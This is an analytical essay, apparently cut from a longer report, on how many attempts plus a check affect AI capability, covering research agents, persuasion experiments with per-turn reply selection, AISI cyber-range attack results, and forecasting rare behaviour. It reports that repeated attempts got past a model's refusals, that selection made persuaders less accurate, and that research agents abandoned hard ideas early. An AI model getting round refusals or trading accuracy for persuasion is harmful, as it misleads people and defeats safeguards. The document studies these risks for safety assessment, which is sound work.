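In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In that experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One of them lies, and a judge who sees only six pixels picks the winner. The author split the task into 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. Some later attempts failed because of details such as a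 missing minus sign, which made the liar help the honest debater.

The author argues that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023, because attempts were so poor that a check would have had nothing to distinguish. Other tasks may look uncheckable today for the same reason. This is plausible for some research tasks, but the example is favourable because the experiment was already published. The author knew what a correct result looked like and could derive the 14 requirements from it. A company that has never sold in a country doesn't have a list of requirements for success there.

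Correct parts can also add up to a bad plan. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents help work out whether a powerful AI system is safe, people or agents may combine the research into an overconfident conclusion even if much of it is correct. Suppose a company starts with even odds on a new product, and three separate reports each favour success by four to one. If the reports are independent, the odds are 64 to 1, a 98% chance of success. If all three rely on the same customer survey, they amount to one report, and the chance is 80%. Every fact in the reports may be correct, so checking the facts one by one wouldn't reveal the mistake of treating the reports as independent.

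Small risks also compound, as in any long task. Ten independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, have a 35% chance of all holding. CEO-Bench connects its simulated decisions so that an agent can't improve one in isolation. If a product fails one group of large customers, the company's reputation suffers with related groups and later with ordinary consumers. Checking each department's plan separately would miss this spreading damage.

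### Training on checkable tasks

In the last substitute, developers train a model on tasks with reliable checks and hope that the skills carry over to tasks that can't be checked, such as strategy. If the skills do carry over, p rises on those tasks, and the user needs fewer attempts and less checking.

Supporters can point to the Moon landings as evidence that general skills carry over to some long, new projects, since the engineers had no earlier crewed landing to practise on. But those engineers could test engines on the ground and fly crews around the Moon before anyone landed, so they had far more intermediate checks than a company or a military commander usually has.

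There is good evidence that skills carry over between checkable tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-written tasks graded by hidden tests. The model's single-attempt success rate rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. The largest gain is less impressive than it sounds, because it was a rise from one success to five on a benchmark of 20 software projects that each take hours. All six benchmarks are programming tasks, so the results don't show whether the training helps with anything else.

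Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested a longer jump, from mathematics to open conversation. They trained a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. A program that checked the final answer rewarded the mathematics, and a reward model trained on human preferences rewarded the conversations. For comparison, they also tested General-Reasoner, a version of the model that other researchers had trained with about 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects. A larger language model then graded the conversations:

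| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with an exact check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The mathematics training clearly helped with conversation. Some of that gain may have come from starting with a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, which might have improved with almost any practice at answering. But the gain was much smaller than the gain from training on conversation, and using 46 times as many checkable questions barely changed it. Transfer in the other direction was much better. Training with a reward model that was never given a correct answer improved mathematics nearly as much as training with the exact check.

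The result is therefore evidence for some carry-over, but against relying on carry-over alone. It comes from small models and single replies, and the judge was a language model. Conversation is also much easier to check than strategy, because a reader can form an opinion of a reply at once. The study doesn't test the larger jump to a plan whose result arrives in five years.

### Open research questions

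Kirgis and colleagues tested whether strong models can do open-ended work that tests can't score. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is working on data unlike its training data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received only the research question. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and access to the web. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

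The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a fault in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the experimental choices "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

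Within ten hours, both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests, mostly on synthetic or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When an agent's reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, criticised the design, the agent mostly added caveats or narrowed its claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

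The reviewers built into the process could in principle have served as verifiers. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and its complaints overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. But Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether it would accept a good paper or rejects everything. In test-suite terms, f looks low and τ is unknown. An outside AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. An agent that wrote papers until this reviewer accepted one would have stopped at an early draft.

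The study includes only five runs, two of them pilots without extended reasoning, so it can't show what many attempts would achieve. If an agent had a 5% chance of writing an acceptable paper, 59 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one. Those attempts would cost $177,000 in model use at full budget, and the original authors would then have to spend days reviewing each paper.

Conference review is an easier check but an unreliable one. NeurIPS twice sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and reporting only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 88%. One system, AI Scientist-v2, had one of three papers score above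 the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop.

The study covered only two research questions. The graders had already answered those questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which may have influenced how they read the logs. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company limits its abilities in AI research. They published the reviews and most of the other material so that others can check their interpretation. Even so, the results contrast sharply with an earlier engineering experiment, in which a similar setup with an older model built and released an iPhone app on its own.

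### What checking costs

The same difficulty can be expressed as a cost. If each attempt costs c to generate and v to check, and a fraction p of attempts is good, finding one good answer with a perfect check costs (c + v)/p on average. Suppose one plan in a hundred is good, an expert charges $2,000 to evaluate a plan, and a model writes one for $100. Finding a good plan then costs $210,000 on average, and would still cost $200,000 if the model's work were free.

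Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this kind of reasoning to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling with cheaper computing, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. They divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
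| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Early uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, fall into the safe industrial zone because people can judge the results in seconds. Strategic plans are moving into the runaway risk zone, since any model can now write a plausible one. Catalini and colleagues argue that the value people get from AI is limited by how much they can verify, and that companies will be tempted to use unchecked output because they gain from the speed while others bear part of the risk. They also argue that using AI to check AI doesn't remove this limit. Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI* that two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors.

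Their evidence for a widening gap is weaker than their theory. Murray reports that they cite the rise in the best SWE-bench score from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. That rise shows how quickly models improved on tasks that come with automatic tests, but it doesn't measure how fast people can check work without them.

The cap is also less strict than it sounds, because experts don't have to check every plan. An automated judge can discard many of the bad ones first. Iyengar analysed language model judges that passed about half of the wrong answers. With p = 0.01, those judges would cut the number of expert reviews per good answer from 100 to about 55, and a judge that passed only 5% of wrong answers would cut it to about six. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI to make more of the world measurable, which would improve such judges.

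A more basic objection is that companies have never verified their strategies. A board picks the plan that seems best and finds out later whether it worked. To add value, AI only has to produce a plan that is better on average than the one the board would have chosen otherwise. By the earlier calculation, using a judge whose scores have a correlation of just 0.3 with the truth to choose among a thousand varied plans still gains almost one standard deviation. But a board that follows a judge with an undetected bias may do worse than it would have without the judge, and the bias matters more as the board compares more plans. Finding out which case applies would require comparing the judge's scores with the real results of many plans, and few companies have tried enough plans to do that.

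## Persuasion: selecting replies by predicted effect

Nothing in a message shows whether it will change a reader's mind, but a researcher can ask people for their opinion before and after they read it. Persuasion is easier to check than strategy because a researcher can repeat this test with thousands of people within days, which no company can do with a market entry. The test meets most of Wei's conditions for a good check, since everyone can agree on the measure beforehand, the answers come within minutes, many people can take part at once, and the result is a graded score. Its weakness is noise, because people's answers also change for many reasons besides the message.

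### What a direct check costs

Suppose a campaigner wants to know which of two messages works better. One group reads each message, everyone rates their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the campaigner compares the two averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and each group has n people, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference of δ four times out of five, a standard test needs δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives roughly

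n = 16σ²/δ²

people per message. With σ = 15 points and δ = 1 point, that is 3,600 people per message. If each of the 7,200 people takes ten minutes and earns £12 an hour, one comparison costs £14,400.

Picking a good message takes far fewer people than proving that it is better than another. Suppose a campaigner has 12 messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of one point. Testing each on 225 people gives every average a standard error of one point. The top-scoring message is then on average 1.15 points better than a typical one, by the same reasoning as for plans scored in a simulator. Testing each on 3,600 people raises that gain to only 1.58 points, and takes 43,200 people instead of 2,700.

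Neither test works inside a conversation. Each reply answers what one person has just written, so there is no group of people in the same position to test it on, and the person is waiting. A persuader choosing among replies therefore needs a program that predicts the effect of each one.

### Twelve candidates at every turn

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built such a predictor in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, then discussed it by text with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the position again, and the effect is the difference between their ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.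 The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 15 points in the final ratings, after adjusting for initial opinions.

The selection worked as follows:

1. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, in which they had measured how each participant's opinion changed.
2. They cut each conversation into its first turn, its first two turns and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the final change from each part. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, to keep it from memorising the examples.
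3. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn. The trained reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used 20 candidates.

This is best-of-N at every turn, with a judge that scores unfinished conversations. The table shows the effect on opinion, in points, with and without selection:

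| Model | Candidates per turn | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

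On average, selection added 2.32 points to the two open Llama models and 0.63 points to the companies' own models. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained the most, rising from about 6 points to about 9. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and above Llama-3.1-405B without selection, which was trained with about fifty times as much computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on the largest models. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the reward model that judged the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o. Anyone who copied the experiment exactly would depend on OpenAI's service for the judge, and the researchers didn't test a judge built on a small open model.

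A persuader would also need the training data. At £12 an hour, 56,283 conversations of nine minutes each cost about £100,000, the same as seven direct comparisons between two messages. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of replies on any issue within moments.

The number of attempts probably did not limit the gain. Choosing one of 12 replies at each of seven turns can make a particular line of argument up to 12^7, or about 36 million, times as likely. Yet selection added only two or three points, so either the replies differed little in their effect or the reward model was poor at telling them apart. Prompting a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, increased its effect by 2.29 points, about as much as selection did.

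Hackenburg and colleagues consider their gain a lower bound because the candidates for each reply all came from the same prompt. Candidates from different prompts would have differed more and given the reward model a wider range to choose from.

### Why the stronger models gained less

They suggest a similar explanation for the smaller gain on the companies' models, which is that further training by the developers may have made the replies more consistent, leaving little to gain from choosing among them. They cite the spread of the reward model's scores for each model's candidates, but a narrow spread could also mean that the reward model did not detect real differences.

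The stronger models may also have already been giving the kind of replies that the reward model scored highly. Selection added 1.15 checkable factual claims per conversation for the Llama models, but only about 0.3 for the companies' models in the third experiment. Across the experiments, the number of such claims was the best predictor of a conversation's effect.

The size of the smaller gain is uncertain. Selection had no measurable effect on the companies' models in the second experiment (−0.08 points, margin of error about one point) but added 0.80 points in the third. The third experiment used 20 candidates instead of 12, but that can't explain much of the difference, because the best of 20 draws from a bell curve is expected to be only about 15% further above the average than the best of 12.

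Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations. From the stronger models' conversations, they picked the quarter in which participants had moved furthest beyond what their background and starting opinion predicted. Training on these added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Noise may be part of the reason. Suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of two points, and measuring each one by a single participant's response adds noise with a standard deviation of 15. The top quarter by measured change would then be only about a third of a point more persuasive than average, because most of those conversations had participants who happened to move a lot. The reward model learned from the same noisy results, but it could average over tens of thousands of them.

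### What the predictor ignores

Selection made the Llama models less accurate, reducing the share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate by 2.22 percentage points. For the companies' models, any fall was too small to detect, as expected if selection changed their replies less.

The cause doesn't seem to be that lies persuade better. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to make up evidence whenever that would help, it made more false claims than when told to use facts as usual, but it was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, offers another possible explanation. A model that packs more claims into a conversation may run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material.

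Hackenburg and colleagues used one part of the data to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection, and another part to measure them. This avoids the inflated estimate that usually results from choosing and measuring them on the same data. These combinations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 over all combinations, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

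A reward model trained on people's reactions learns to penalize false claims only if people react badly to them. A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that people mostly don't. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People's reactions can therefore help select persuasive replies but are almost useless for checking whether those replies are true.

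The predictor also has errors that a direct test would avoid. Its training data came from paid participants in online surveys, who may respond differently from voters or customers. The conversations were with models available in 2024, although the gains for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o suggest that the predictor still worked on models it hadn't seen. Choosing from 12 or 20 candidates probably doesn't cause the over-optimisation that affects any reward model, but choosing from thousands would.

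### Persuading without selection

Models can also persuade well without selecting among replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several groups of people. Each persuader tried to change a stranger's opinion on one of ten UK policy issues in a text conversation. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, each of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

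| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The lead came from prompting alone. The models were told to use facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The method used no reward model and did not choose among candidate replies, so each message was a single attempt.

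Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, and how far each conversation had moved the other person. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, so that it sent about 55 words after about 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

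The simplest reading is that AI's lead depends on how much information it can deliver. The reward model in the earlier study also favoured replies with more claims, so a prompt that asks for many facts may produce much of the gain that selection produced there. The limit on the AI changed both length and speed, though, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

The same study shows that a persuader's results are a poor measure of their ability. The tournament chose its winners by their measured effect on real people, so human responses served as the verifier for human persuaders. The winners did 2.5 points better than random workers, but they also had more practice, better pay and four days' notice. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders within a group differ in true ability by only about 0.7 points, while the thirteen conversations a typical winner held measure that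 ability with a standard error of about four points. If the contestants' abilities varied that little, the tournament mostly picked lucky ones, and most of the 2.5 points came from the practice and the incentives.

How persuasive a model is in a single attempt is a separate question from how much a check can add by choosing among many attempts. In the 2026 study, single attempts beat every group of experts without any check. In the 2025 study, a learned check added about three points to a weak model and much less to strong ones. Conversely, the Pythia models had reliable tests for contest programs but still solved none of the problems after 10,000 attempts each. The lack of a good verifier for persuasion is therefore a reason to expect little from extra attempts, but not a reason to expect that a model persuades badly.

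### Donations and clicks as a check

People give up nothing by changing their opinion on a survey, so a persuader might prefer to measure what they do. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

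Donations are harder to fake than opinions, but they are a noisier measure. The margins of error imply a standard deviation of roughly 40 pence. Detecting a five-pence difference in average donation between two messages would take about 1,000 people per message, and detecting a one-penny difference would take about 26,000.

Comparing click rates takes even more people. If 2% of people click on one advertisement and 2.2% on another, a standard test needs about 80,000 people per advertisement to find the better one. An advertiser already planning to show the advertisements to a million people can run this test at no extra cost. Someone with a large audience can therefore test messages directly and may not need a predictor, at least when many people see the same message.

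A search improves whatever the check measures, which may not be the intended effect. A click shows that a headline made somebody curious, not that it changed their mind. Changing someone's opinion may not change their actions either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of AI on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A reward model trained on survey ratings might therefore choose the wrong replies for a campaign that wants petition signatures.

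Real-world feedback also comes only from people who respond. The experiments paid participants for conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and AISI considers it unclear whether people would hold such conversations by choice. A campaign that got feedback only from people who kept talking would learn what persuades people who enjoy discussing politics.

### What the experiments leave unmeasured

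Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after the first experiment. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation decision was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

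Nobody has measured whether the gain from selecting replies lasts. If it faded at the same rate as the rest of AI's effect, it would shrink from 2.32 points to about 0.34, and detecting it would take about 31,000 people per group. Training a reward model to predict lasting change would take about 2.6 million conversations, nearly fifty times as many as for immediate change, because the signal would be about seven times weaker and the noise no smaller. The first results would also take several months to arrive.

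A real persuader can also talk to the same person more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. A reward model trained on single conversations can't predict this either, because its training data has no examples of what works in later conversations.

In elections and most markets, someone argues the other side. Participants in these experiments heard one persuader at a time, so the reward model learned which replies work when nobody rebuts them. A claim that impresses someone in a survey may hurt the persuader's case once a rival shows that it is false. This risk matters more for a method that makes false claims more common. If both sides had equally good systems, their gains might also cancel out.

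Methods that rely on averages are weakest at persuading one particular person, such as a judge or a minister. Suppose two similar people talk to the same Llama model, one with selection and one without. With an average gain of 2.32 points and a standard deviation of 15, the person whose replies were selected ends up with the higher rating only about 54% of the time. Tailoring the conversation to the individual hardly helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial opinion and, in later experiments, details such as age and party, the average gain was 0.43 points.

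That small gain suggests that people respond to a message in much the same way. If so, a reply that works on average is also a reasonable choice for a stranger. But a minister who has followed an issue for years may already know the facts that impress a survey participant. Persuading the minister is also a one-off task. The persuader can't test twelve replies on the minister and keep the best, because the first reply changes how the minister responds to the second.

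## What many attempts imply for judging a weak model safe

People often judge an AI model safe because it is too weak to do serious harm. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, takes a certain level of ability.
2. The model failed a test that requires this ability.
3. So nobody can do the task with this model, and its developer can release it with fewer safeguards.

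The objection is that a few failures don't support step 3. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will usually fail ten times in a row, but someone who makes 300 attempts and can recognise a success has a 95% chance of getting one.

The objection relies on assumptions too. The model's success rate p must be above zero, the user must be able to check results reliably and pay for the attempts, and the failed attempts must not expose the user. These assumptions are easiest to examine in computer security, because AISI has published results from repeated attempts at the same attacks.

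### Dangerous tasks with and without a check

An intruder on a network can tell at once whether they have gained control of a computer, so they need no separate check to know whether an attack has worked. Success is also clear in AISI's shorter security tests, the capture-the-flag tasks, where a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system and a wrong answer never passes. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

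Instructions for making a dangerous substance have no such check. A reader without expertise would struggle to tell right instructions from wrong ones, and testing them takes materials, time and personal risk, so a thousand versions would help that reader little more than one. Harmless tasks show a similar pattern. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found the largest gains from extra computation where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a language model grades against doctors' criteria, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

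On some tasks, a user can check only part of the result. Someone who asks a model for something forbidden can see at once whether it refused, even if they can't judge the answer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, but that a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals. Refusals therefore give little protection against a user who keeps trying, though the difficulty of judging the answer may still give some.

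### Any run, the average run and every run

AISI tests longer attacks on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look at the network to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 runs and was the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower.

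AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The table's last column gives a 95% interval, the range of true success rates that fits each result.

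| Range | Model | Runs finished | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

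People can summarise ten runs in three ways, and each suits a different question.

An evaluator can count a task as solved if any run succeeds, since one success in ten runs proves that the model can do it. This is the right measure for an attacker who can start again after each failure. But whether a success turns up depends on how many runs the evaluator does. A model with a true success rate of 30% succeeds at least once in ten runs 97% of the time, while one with a rate of 5% does so only 40% of the time. Ten failures in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 26%, which is far too high to call the model incapable.

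A 30% success rate means about 3.3 runs per success, so the average success rate is the right basis for estimating what an attack costs. AISI also reports average progress, which doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but ten runs that all stopped at step 22 would give the same average without any finished attack.

Someone with only one chance needs a model that succeeds on almost every run. The Astra models come close to this on Zero Energy, so extra attempts would add little. OpenAI also already rates both at the critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Neither model is weak, so the argument that a weak model is safe doesn't apply to them.

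Ten runs are too few to compare models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes more than a third of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 on the same range. The newer Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of real improvement, since no model had finished that range before.

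### More runs or longer runs

No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. So a thousand runs of one million tokens each would probably all have failed, even though one long run might have succeeded. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern on shorter tasks, about 8% of which models solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

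AISI illustrates the danger of low token limits with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The same 50 million tokens would also allow 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. Together, these attempts would solve between 5% and 72% of the tasks, depending on how unevenly the model's successes are spread over them, so they could do much worse or much better than the one long run.

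*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of spending tokens, using six models and five sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with five runs per task. Splitting a budget over several runs helped most on plain questions and least in environments that keep their state, such as a software project. The comparison leaves out the security tasks, but a network also keeps its state, so splitting may help less there too.

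A simple calculation shows how far many runs could lift a weaker model. Suppose The Last Ones had 32 equally hard steps and one mistake ended the run. A model that finished 30% of its runs would then get each step right about 96% of the time. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At the lower price, a 95% chance of one finished run would take:

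| Chance of getting each step right | Runs finished | Runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 86 | $102 |
| 80% | 0.08% | 3,780 | $4,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.3 billion | 13 billion | $15 billion |

So many attempts could cheaply rescue a model that is slightly too weak, but they do nothing for one that is much too weak.

In real runs a model can retry a failed step, so the objection is weaker than the table suggests. GLM-5.2, which AISI rated the most capable open model for security in mid-2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. A model that stalls with most of its budget left has probably tried the next step many times already, and a new run would bring it back to the same obstacle. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of security skill or from trouble keeping a long task going. If the trouble is with long tasks, a person who steered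 the model past the obstacle might help more than any number of runs.

### How many failures go unnoticed

Suppose each attempt at a target succeeds with probability p, and each failure alerts the defenders with probability d, which ends the attack. The chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone notices is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

This is the formula for the precision ceiling of an imperfect test, with the detection rate in place of the false acceptance rate. If defenders notice one failure in ten, a model with p = 0.3 gets in 81% of the time. A model with p = 0.01 gets in only 9% of the time, however many attempts its user makes. Good monitoring therefore works best against weak models, whose users depend on repetition.

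This protection is weaker against an attacker who doesn't care which organisation they get into, because they can move on after being caught. With 100 similar targets, a 9% chance of getting into each one still means about nine successes. The protection is also weaker when defenders can't see the search, as when an attacker looks for flaws in a widely sold program on their own computers.

AISI's ranges provide little evidence about detection. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further differences from a real company: some Windows protections were off, the latest patches were missing, and the network was small and had no real users. A mistake in its setup also let the models reach internal systems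 from the start, though without passwords.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. He expects such attacks to be detectable, but according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, he adds that detection helps only if defenders react in time. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra's overall ability had risen sharply. Irregular also found that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

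AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is fair for what the models could do on this range with more tokens or better software around them, but it doesn't apply to a monitored network, where the same runs might have ended early.

### Who can run the check

Defenders can run the same search on their own systems, with the advantages that they know how the systems work and can make any number of attempts without getting caught. AISI set several recent models to work on a copy of its own systems, and each model found flaws worth fixing. The defender's job is still harder in one way, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed or didn't fix.

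A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can also intervene. Thousands of failed attacks would appear in its records, and it can block the user or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it releases a model for anyone to download. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in security tasks, and Haigh expects that during 2027 open models will reach the ability the Astra models showed.

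Because many attempts can add capability, judging a model too weak to be dangerous is riskier when the model is open. The price of computing falls over time, so the same money buys more attempts each year, and people find better ways to use a model after its release. If the judgment turns out to be wrong, the developer can't take the model back.

### Rare behaviour and lasting aims

Safety researchers call what a model tends to do unasked its disposition. Selection affects disposition differently from what a model can do when somebody wants it to. Picking the most power-seeking answer out of a million produces one power-seeking text, but the model's parameters stay the same, and its next answer comes from the same distribution as before. Choosing among answers can't give a model a lasting aim or an awareness of its situation that it didn't have, although training it on the chosen answers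 might.

Yet a model can behave harmfully without having a lasting aim. If it does so once in a million uses, a billion uses will include about a thousand cases. When the model acts directly, by sending a message or deleting a file, those cases can do damage without anyone selecting them. Ordinary tests will miss behaviour this rare, because seeing one case with 95% probability takes about three million trials. A test of 10,000 trials with no cases is still consistent with a rate that would produce 300,000 cases in a billion uses.

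Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such cases from small tests. They observed that a prompt has a probability of producing a given behaviour even if the behaviour never appears in the test. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of prompts of one kind, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for a dangerous chemical out of a model.
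2. Estimate the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour. For a fixed piece of text this takes a single calculation, because the model assigns a probability to every token.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, fit a line to them on a suitable scale, and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

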